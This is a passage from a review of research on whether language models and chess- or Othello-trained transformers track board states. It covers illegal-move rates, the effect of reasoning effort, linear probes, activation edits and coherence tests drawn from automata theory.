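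Checks explain only part of the rise in GPT-4o's illegal moves. In positions without a check, its illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7 per cent after random moves to 51.7 per cent in random placements. Checks explain nearly all of the illegal moves that GPT-5 made at moderate effort. In random placements, it made illegal moves in about 59 of the 270 positions with a check (21.9 per cent) and about 2 of the 230 without one (0.9 per cent). With time to reason and no check on the board, GPT-5 almost always followed the rules, even in positions unlike any it could have seen in a game.

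### Time to reason

Pleiss and colleagues expect an agent that knows the rules to take longer in unfamiliar positions, but not to break the rules more often. Most of the models they tested had little opportunity to slow down. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have no reasoning setting, and the researchers ran Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings. The required answer format also put the move before the justification, so a model that followed the instructions had to choose a move before writing any analysis.

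Claude often did not follow the instructions. It began 201 of its 1,500 answers with written analysis and reached the researchers' 1,024-token limit, and 200 of these answers were for random placements. The researchers counted a truncated answer as an illegal move if it contained no legal move. Without the truncated answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves in random placements falls from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent, close to Gemini's. The remaining positions are not a random sample and may be easier than the ones Claude tried to analyse at length. But the difference between the two rates reflects the token limit and the answer format as well as Claude's knowledge of chess.

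GPT-5 at moderate effort used more tokens on less familiar positions, much as the researchers said a competent player should. It used about 3,400 per common position, 11,800 per random-move position and 17,000 per random placement. Its illegal moves disappeared in the first two classes and fell from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent in the third. The average loss from its legal moves in random placements also fell, from 537 centipawns to 186. The researchers did not test a higher setting, so it is unknown whether more reasoning would have removed the remaining errors.

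They nevertheless interpret the effect of reasoning pessimistically. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in random placements as in common positions at minimal effort, and about 25 times as high at moderate effort. But this ratio grew because the loss in common positions fell to only 12 centipawns. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 40 centipawns per move in common positions and by about 550 in random placements.

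They also divided the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens used. Each thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5 per cent in common positions but only 3.8 per cent in random placements. They took this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the loss cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so with the 17,000 tokens GPT-5 used per random placement, even perfect play would have yielded only 5.9 per cent per thousand. The measure therefore penalises the model for using more tokens on harder positions.

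The claim that progress is slowing is based on a comparison across model generations that leaves out reasoning, the main source of improvement in random placements. Average loss in these positions fell from 989 centipawns for GPT-3.5 to 849 for GPT-4o and 838 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, but GPT-5's loss at moderate effort was 287.

The study had no human baseline either. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which experts and novices had to detect double checks. Error rates were below 1 per cent, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But the task was simplified, so the experiment does not show how often people would overlook a check among twenty randomly placed pieces, particularly if they had to answer at once.

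### Applying the rules and following a game

The GPT-3.5 model in this study was gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model that had also done badly in Acher's tests. Slatton's report was about a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the chat model's failure in 62.8 per cent of the most common openings does not contradict it. Input format may also have contributed to the difference in results, since Slatton's report concerned PGN records and this study used FEN. Pleiss and colleagues did not vary the format, and they acknowledge that a model's tokeniser may break the FEN of an unusual position into unfamiliar fragments.

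FEN also limits what the results can show about world models. A model that receives FEN only has to read the position and apply the rules to it, without following a list of moves. Failure at this task is evidence against a flexible command of the rules, but neither failure nor success shows whether the model can track the pieces when it reads an ordinary game record, which gives only the moves.

An older experiment did require models to follow moves, though only a few. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 could tell if four-move openings were legal, both in normal chess and in a game where the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In normal chess, "1. Nf3" is legal. After the swap, the nearest knight starts on f1 and cannot reach f3, but it can reach g3, which no knight can reach on the first move of a normal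 game. A model that had only memorized familiar openings would wrongly judge 1. Nf3 legal and 1. Ng3 illegal in the swapped game.

The researchers also asked the models where the knights and bishops now stood, to check that they had understood the change. Chess was one of eleven tasks, which included arithmetic in other number bases and programming with a changed indexing rule. The models did consistently worse on the altered versions, often by a wide margin, even where GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check. They mostly still did better than chance, and models that did better on the normal version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum. They granted that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if time were limited, but expected people to manage if given enough. They tested models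 from early 2023, before reasoning models existed.

### A network trained only on chess

A general-purpose model might fail in strange positions because transformers cannot learn the rules in a form that generalises, or because it lacked suitable training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, provide evidence against the first explanation. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. Like the models in the Pleiss study, it received each position in FEN and nothing forced its moves to be legal, but it could not write out any reasoning as those models could.

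The researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions like these. It made legal moves in all 2,000 ordinary test positions, in 97.2 per cent of the positions with extra pieces and in 97.6 per cent of those with same-coloured bishops. In 1,000 puzzles with such piece sets, it made only four illegal moves, each with a piece that was shielding its king from attack. Three of the eight genuine mistakes that Acher examined in games by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were of the same kind.

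The most extreme test used boards with two to four white rooks, 3 to 15 white knights and a lone black king. The network still made legal moves 90.2 per cent of the time, but its move matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2 per cent of positions, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary ones. It could usually apply the rules even on boards where it rarely found the best move. However, legal moves were easier to make on these boards than on random placements, because a lone king cannot give check and White therefore never had to escape one.

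Mészáros and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's first moves were legal in 96.5 per cent of the starting positions. This is weak evidence, because the pawns start in their usual places and a model that always advanced the king's pawn would score 100 per cent. Full games are more informative. In Chess960 tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, 99.4 per cent of the network's moves were legal, but it finished fifth of six players, compared with third in standard chess.

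In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 96.0 per cent of the model's moves were legal and it finished last. It had learned to play for checkmate, which is impossible for Black in Horde. It still won 76 of 250 games as Black, apparently because capturing pieces is a good strategy under either objective.

These results show that a transformer can learn rules that largely hold outside its training data, without working through the position in writing. The network trained only on half a billion labelled positions, however, so the results do not show that language models have learned such rules.

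Training on chess positions does not guarantee legal moves in unfamiliar ones. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of a network with 25 million weights and tested them on checkmate puzzles. The version trained only on positions from games between Stockfish engines made legal moves 28.3 per cent of the time. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions did so 98.5 per cent of the time, and the version trained on both sets did so 99.5 per cent of the time.

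Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position in the training data. But the engine games supplied only 54,681 positions, while the puzzles supplied about 244 times as many. The network went through each engine-game position thousands of times, which encourages memorisation whatever the positions are like. The experiment shows that a network can fit a small set of positions without learning rules that carry over to others, but it does not separate the effects of variety and quantity.

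### Tests of newer reasoning models

Recent comparisons of reasoning models mostly stay close to familiar play. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each model the position in FEN and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves, and allows three retries after an illegal move. One version of the test varies the openings but draws them from the 20 most popular two-move openings on Lichess, so it tests adaptation to different kinds of normal game.

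Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions from games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with moves by Stockfish at varying strengths. Each position has a single best move, which the model must find from the FEN. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no model had found more than 40 per cent of the moves. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles; the best two solved 75 per cent and the others 40 to 50 per cent. These results supply the human comparison that the Pleiss study lacks, but only for finding the best move. The benchmark has no matching set of familiar positions, so it cannot show whether unfamiliar positions lower accuracy more for humans or for models.

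*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tests models on retrograde problems, in which the solver must work out how a position arose under the ordinary rules. Some problems ask for a complete game of a given length that ends in the position, and others ask for the only possible final moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, gave a wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Its rating in ordinary games at that setting is 1531 on one leaderboard.

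The failure rates overstate how hard such problems are for Astra in general, because Pricope chose ten of the twelve tasks partly based on Astra's earlier results. In the larger pool of 58 problems, Astra had solved 11 on both attempts without code.

In one problem, Astra had to construct a game of exactly 45 single moves. It found a legal game of 47 and argued that 45 was impossible because a black pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In the reference solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. Astra wrongly assumed that events could only happen in the order they did in the game it had found. This was a failure of search and proof, which these problems test, and is no sign that Astra had lost track of the board, since all 47 of its moves were legal.

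## Probes and interventions in models trained only on game records

Moves alone cannot show whether a language model tracks the board, and outsiders cannot look inside gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI has not released its weights. Several researchers have instead trained small transformers only on game records, with no English text, diagrams or statement of the rules. The researchers have the weights, the activations and all the training data, so they can test whether the network represents the board and whether it uses that representation to choose its moves.

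### Asking a model where the pieces are

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), the earliest of these studies, examined a model's outputs rather than its activations. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation, which gives the starting and ending square of each move. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is written "f1b5", and each square is a single token. The researchers could therefore give the model a game followed by the starting square of the next move, such as "f1", and see which ending square it predicted. If a bishop stood on f1 and the model predicted "g1", it had apparently failed to track that the piece was a bishop, since bishops move only diagonally. If it predicted "g2" while a pawn of the same colour stood there, it had apparently lost track of the pawn.

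Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game and reached by a sequence of moves that did not occur in the training data. When the prompt named the piece that moved next in the actual game, the model completed the move legally 97.7 per cent of the time. When it named another piece that could have moved, the rate was 91.9 per cent. They had expected this drop, because people rarely make pointless moves and the other piece often had no sensible move. The test therefore measures both knowledge of the board and habits of good play.

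A second version of the model could be tested more directly. During training, the researchers added a letter for the kind of piece to a random 15 per cent of the moves. At test time they gave the model a game without these letters, followed by a single letter such as "N" for knight, and the model had to name a square from which a knight could move. It was always right when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the actual game, and right 99.6 per cent of the time for other kinds. When trained on only 15,000 games, it was right 91.3 and 89.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

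The model also did worse when it could attend only to the last 50 tokens, which cover 25 moves. Legal completions fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent with 50,000 training games, and from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent with 200,000. A conventional chess program updates its board after each move and then no longer needs the moves that led to the position. The transformer's dependence on old moves suggests that it recomputes the board from the whole record each time.

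These prompts show that the model can locate the pieces, but not whether it uses that information to choose a move. The second version had also received hints about the pieces in training. Resolving these doubts requires measurements inside the network.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers first freeze the model's weights and run the model on thousands of games. At each point where a move is due, they record the activations after one chosen layer, which in most of these studies are a list of 512 numbers. They also record the true contents of the board, which an ordinary program can work out from the moves. They then fit a classifier that predicts the contents of a square from the 512 numbers. For a linear probe, the prediction is

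$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is a table of weights belonging to the probe. In chess, $W$ produces 13 weighted sums for each square, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece (six in each colour) and one for an empty square. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Each square and each layer has its own $W$. Finally, the researchers measure how often the most probable answer is correct in games that they did not use to train the probe.

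A probe's accuracy means little on its own. In the main Othello experiment, about 53 per cent of squares were empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right more than half the time. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, because its random weights scramble the moves without erasing them. A probe trained on that network may still learn that a square is occupied if someone has played there.

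Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with the same design but random weights. Anything this second probe can decode does not depend on the network's training. If it is almost as accurate as the first, the first probe is mostly using common board patterns and traces of the input. If it is much less accurate, training has made the board much easier to read from the activations.

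Even a large gap shows only that the state can be decoded. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation. The activations must carry information about the thing represented, they must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and they must be able to misrepresent it. Probing tests only the first. An intervention tests the second and also bears on the third, because a successful edit makes the encoded board contradict the moves in the network's input. Millière and Buckner add that the change in behaviour should not be the kind that any disturbance would cause.

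### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record is a list of squares. It shows which squares are occupied, but a disc can change colour many times, so a reader has to follow the game to know its current colour.

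Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. A second model, trained on about 110,000 games from human championships, predicted an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time.

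To test whether Othello-GPT had memorised its games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent on sequences it could not have seen. Memorised sequences cannot explain this result, although the copy may have seen some of the positions, since different sequences can lead to the same position.

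Linear probes seemed to find almost no board inside the network. The best one misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, compared with 26.7 per cent for the best on a random network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer neural network, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Such a probe might in principle compute the board itself, but the same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent of squares on the random network, so most of the computation must have taken place in Othello-GPT. On the model trained on championship games, the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares.

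The next step was to change one disc inside the network without changing the moves it had read. Ordinary training adjusts weights while leaving the data fixed. Li and colleagues left the weights fixed and adjusted the activations, using the rule

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. After several steps, the probe reads a black disc where it had read a white one. Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

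They tested this on 1,000 positions. For each one, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the legal moves missing from that list and the illegal moves in it. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. The edited network therefore included about six illegal moves per 100 positions.

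In another 1,000 positions, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach. It worked at least as well there, reducing the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned what to play on such boards by memorising positions from its training games, so it had to apply something like the ordinary rules to the position the edit created inside it.

Li and colleagues also edited the model's representation of each square in turn to see which squares affected a particular prediction. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if the model was predicting good moves and not just legal ones. Edits that only damaged the network would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

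### Coding squares as "mine" or "yours"

The network used the board effectively, yet linear probes, which rely on weighted sums, could not read the board accurately from it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. The first linear probes had classified squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

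The two codings contain the same information as long as one knows whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ always has the same sign as their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The original linear probe therefore failed because it was trained to read $c$ from a network that stored $m$.

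The size of the failure fits this account. If 53 per cent of squares are empty, a probe that recognises all of them and guesses the colour of every disc will be right about 76 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for black and white was right 75 per cent of the time. Their random control is less informative, because it scored about 35 per cent and always answering "empty" would have scored higher. A better comparison is their baseline that predicts the most common content of each square at each stage of the game, which was right 61.8 per cent of the time.

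"Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful categories for predicting Othello moves. A legal move must trap the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so a network that uses this coding can apply one rule to both players. Nanda and colleagues found that some parts of the attention mechanism used only the moves of the player to move, and others only the opponent's. After the first layer's attention step, a probe could predict whether a square was empty with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The network can compute this just by checking whether the square's token has appeared in the record.

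The new coding made editing much simpler. Each label in a linear probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}.$$

They did this at every layer. Changing a disc's colour in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the earlier, more elaborate method. Removing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

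The board representation did not explain all of the network's predictions, however. From about move 30 of 60, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a network can do well without knowing every disc's colour. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in the second half of games, where they reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network uses the board alongside simpler ways of finding legal moves. Others have asked whether the board representation is only a large set of rules of thumb.

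### A board that a network does not use

A further Othello study shows why an accurate probe is not enough. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with one to eight layers on random games. The smallest had one layer and one attention unit, and about 95 per cent of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activations, about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network (90.8 per cent).

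The researchers then took pairs of positions that differed only in the last move and edited the activations for one position to match the board of the other. If the network used the board, its predictions should have switched too. In the eight-layer network, they largely did when the edit was in the middle layers and the game was not far advanced. In the one-layer networks, they did not switch, so those networks did not causally use the board, even though it could be decoded from their activations.

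This is because an edit to the output of a network's only layer leaves no later layer to work out which moves the new board allows. Only the final step remains, which turns the activations into scores for the possible moves. Large networks have the same problem in their last layers. In the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes were most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues inferred that the network uses the board in its middle layers and then just carries the information along. Probing only the last layer would therefore have revealed an almost perfect board after the network had stopped using it. The network as a whole did use the board, and four layers were enough to obtain a similar result.

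### Chess learned from human games

The successful edits to Othello-GPT all involved the model trained on random games. Similar attempts on the model trained on human games had produced poor results. This limited what anyone could conclude about language models, because random play covers the possible games evenly and there is no comparable way to generate code or prose. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello collection was too small, so he turned to chess and used 16 million games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in that collection.

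Adam Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character of a PGN record. The larger one had 50 million weights, far fewer than commercial language models have. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it scored 64 per cent against Stockfish's lowest setting, which he estimated at about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond each side's tenth move.

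Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 games that were not in the model's training data and tested them on another 10,000. Like Nanda and colleagues, he separated the player to move from the opponent, fitting one set of probes to White's turns and another to Black's. The best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the 16-layer model, compared with 74.7 per cent in a random network of the same design. On average, the probes got about one square wrong in every four boards for the trained model and about 16 squares wrong per board for the random network.

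Karvonen then edited the model's internal representation of the board. He had the model generate a move, identified the piece being moved, and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. If the move was a pawn advance from c2, for example, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". He left the PGN record unchanged, so the pawn was still on c2 in the game the model was given. He sampled five new moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the original board and on the board without the piece.

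| 16-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited model scored only 40.5 per cent on the altered board, mainly because it kept moving the missing piece. Karvonen had chosen to remove the piece the model was most likely to move, which partly explains the low baseline. The edit raised the score to 92.0 per cent. In the 8-layer model, it raised the score from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent.

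The rates on the original board suggest that the edit did more than stop the model from mentioning c2. After the edit, 14.6 per cent of the moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0 per cent were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only if the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, which the white pawn would have prevented. Suppressing a piece's moves alone would not lead the model to treat its square as free for other pieces.

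However, the remaining 8.0 per cent of moves were illegal even on the altered board. In one example, removing the c2 pawn also made the other pawns harder for the probe to read, evidently because the direction for one pawn overlaps with the directions for other pieces. The success rate also depended on which layer Karvonen edited. When he edited only one of the model's eight layers, the rate ranged from 7.7 per cent at the first layer to 85.5 per cent in the middle, and was 42.5 per cent at the last.

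Part of the problem was the strength of the edit. Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and found one that produced legal moves about 98 per cent of the time. This figure is an upper limit because he chose the strength by looking at the resulting moves. He also compared the edited model only with an unedited one, so the experiment does not show how much harm an equally strong edit in a random direction would do. The moves onto vacated squares are still hard to explain unless the model uses its representation of the board. Together with the Othello edits, they show that small specialised transformers can learn a representation of the board state that probes can decode and that affects their moves.

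### How many whole boards are correct

An accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square sounds close to perfect, but a chessboard has 64 squares and one mistake can make a move illegal. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards without any error would be

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77.$$

*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's blog post that preceded the paper, reported 99.2 per cent accuracy for a model trained on games by Stockfish. At that accuracy, about 60 per cent of boards would be entirely correct. The post also reported 98.6 per cent for the 16-layer model trained on human games, which would mean about 41 per cent of boards were entirely correct.

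Errors are probably not independent. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square makes two errors, one where the knight stands and one where the probe places it. When errors are grouped like this, the same number of them affects fewer boards. At 99.6 per cent accuracy, the average number of errors per board is $64 \times 0.004$, or about 0.26. The share of boards with at least one error cannot be larger than this average, so at least 74 per cent of boards must be entirely correct, however the errors are distributed. If errors always came in pairs on the same board, the minimum would be 87 per cent.

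These are estimates, because Karvonen reported accuracy by square, not by board. Nanda and colleagues did look for complete boards in Othello, to compare when the board and the legal moves appeared. They gave no overall percentage, but the share of positions in which no layer yielded a fully correct board grew towards the end of the game.

A chess model can make legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time with an imperfect internal board, because most squares have no bearing on the move it chooses. A misread pawn on a7, for example, does not affect a rook moving along the first row. Some of the errors may also come from the probe rather than the model. Even so, an accuracy above 99 per cent per square is compatible with errors in a substantial minority of positions.

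### Player skill and strange openings

Human games also contain information that is not on the board, such as the players' skill. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a model can predict human moves better by estimating how good the players are. Karvonen trained his models on game records that did not include ratings, but he found that a linear probe could still tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a random network.

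To test whether the model used this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting "skill vector" should make the model play as if the game were between strong players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. In ordinary games against Stockfish's lowest setting, adding the vector raised the 16-layer model's score only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9 per cent, although over 98 per cent of the moves were still legal.

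The vector had a much larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding it raised the model's score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as games between weak players.

This helps with the question, left open by Carlini's puzzles, of whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was imitating weak players after a nonsensical history or losing track of the position. In Karvonen's model, imitation was clearly part of the explanation, because adding a vector for skill more than doubled the score without giving the model any new information about the board. The score remained well below 69.6 per cent, and mistakes about the position could account for some of the difference. But random moves can also leave one side far ahead, which would pull even a strong player's score towards 50 per cent. The experiment also does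 not establish that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much larger model with different training, behaved as it did for the same reason.

### Seven kinds of model

Researchers have since applied similar methods to checkers and mazes, and to other network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. Every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time when trained on all of the synthetic games, but about 34 to 77 per cent of the time when trained on only 2,000 games. Earlier training on ordinary text generally did not help. After training on the full set of championship games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 5.6 per cent of the time if it had started from random weights and 13.6 per cent if it had first learned from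 text.

The models did much worse when they had to make two moves in a row. Even those trained on all the synthetic games had error rates between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, whereas two separate 0.1 per cent chances of error would give a rate of only about 0.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard connect the difficulty with planning and strategy, but a legal move requires neither. The models may instead have been less reliable after a move of their own than after one from a recorded game.

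The researchers compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear transformation that would map one model's activations onto another's for the same games. After this alignment, the similarity between models ranged from 69.2 to 97.2 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 99 per cent. They also found examples in which the square represented most similarly to the predicted move was next to it on the board, although the models had received no information about the board's layout.

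Yuan and Søgaard's view that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes seems doubtful. Two networks that read the same moves may have similar activations because both record the latest move and the length of the game, whether or not they represent the discs. Comparing untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input. The aligned models had also learned from only 20,000 games, and with that much synthetic data the models in the comparison made illegal predictions 27 to 38 per cent of the time. Their high similarity therefore cannot mean that they shared an accurate representation of the board. The study shows that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal Othello moves, but the evidence that such networks use an internal representation of the board comes from the edits to Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess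 models.

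## Tests of whether the learned state is coherent

Editing the internal boards of Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess models changed the moves they predicted, so these networks use the board that a probe can read. But they may not have learned how the board behaves in every game. A network could work out each square with many local rules of thumb that are right in common games and wrong in rare ones. A probe's average accuracy over ordinary games would hardly reveal those errors.

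### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In 2024, researchers who examined a version of Othello-GPT neuron by neuron found rules of this kind. One neuron, a single unit of the network that produces one number, is in the second layer and responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This is usually right, because the new disc often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and all of them then belong to the player who has just moved. If the new disc has only trapped discs in another direction, that row is unchanged, so the rule gives the wrong colour and later layers have to correct it. The neuron does not apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

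The network adds up many such rules, some for and some against a given colour, and a probe's reading of a square often changes repeatedly in the early layers. Other neurons use the board state to detect legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For 75 per cent of them, the researchers found a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that detected, almost without error, whether any of a group of patterns permitting the same move was present. Some neurons track the number of moves played, which helps because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

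These neurons only partly explain the network's predictions. Switching off a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 per cent. The effect may be small because several neurons detect the same pattern. The researchers had not yet tried rebuilding the network from the rules, which would be a more decisive test. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with a "bag" of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

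A world model could be made of such rules. An ordinary program that finds legal Othello moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if a machine ran them all at once, the algorithm would be hard to recognise. A transformer's architecture favours running such checks in parallel. A person updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also cannot reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board appears only in later layers, too late for the layers that compute the current one. Many fallible rules applied in parallel may be close to the best such a network can do. They amount to a world model if together they give the right state for every history of moves, which researchers can test without examining the network's internals.

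### Two tests from automata theory

Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised tests of coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The tests apply to deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps.

They first showed why the share of legal next moves is a poor measure. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and a move is legal if the column has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. It can do this without any information about the board because nearly all boards allow the same next moves.

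The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, supplies a better criterion. Two states differ if and only if some continuation, which may be long, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from this. In the compression test, the model must accept the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. In the distinction test, the two histories reach different states, and the model must accept continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

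In chess, a model fails the compression test if it accepts the reply 2... d5 after "1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3" but rejects it after "1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3", which reaches the same position. The distinction test can use "1. e4 e5" and "1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7 3. Ke1 Ke8", which differ only in the right to castle. The same next moves are legal in both games, and the shortest continuations that separate them are five moves long, counting each player's moves singly. One of them is Nf3, Nc6, Bc4, Bc5, O-O, which is legal only in the first game. A model that did not track the king moves would still score perfectly on a test of the next move alone.

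To score the distinction test, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the states after the histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $L(q)$ be the set of legal continuations from a state, and $L_m(s)$ the set that the model accepts after a history. The boundary $B$ contains the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, each cut off at the first move that separates the two. $B_m$ is the corresponding set for the model. Then

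$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the compression test, the paired histories have no real differences between them, so a pair scores 1 if the model shows no difference and 0 if it shows any. Since a language model gives every token some probability, the tests also need a threshold. In the main experiments, a continuation counted as accepted if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent.

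### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions. Each training sequence contained a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, then directions such as "north" or "east". The state was the current intersection and the destination. One transformer learned from the shortest routes for real taxi trips, another from the shortest routes on maps with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

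All three networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there.

| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours |
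|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

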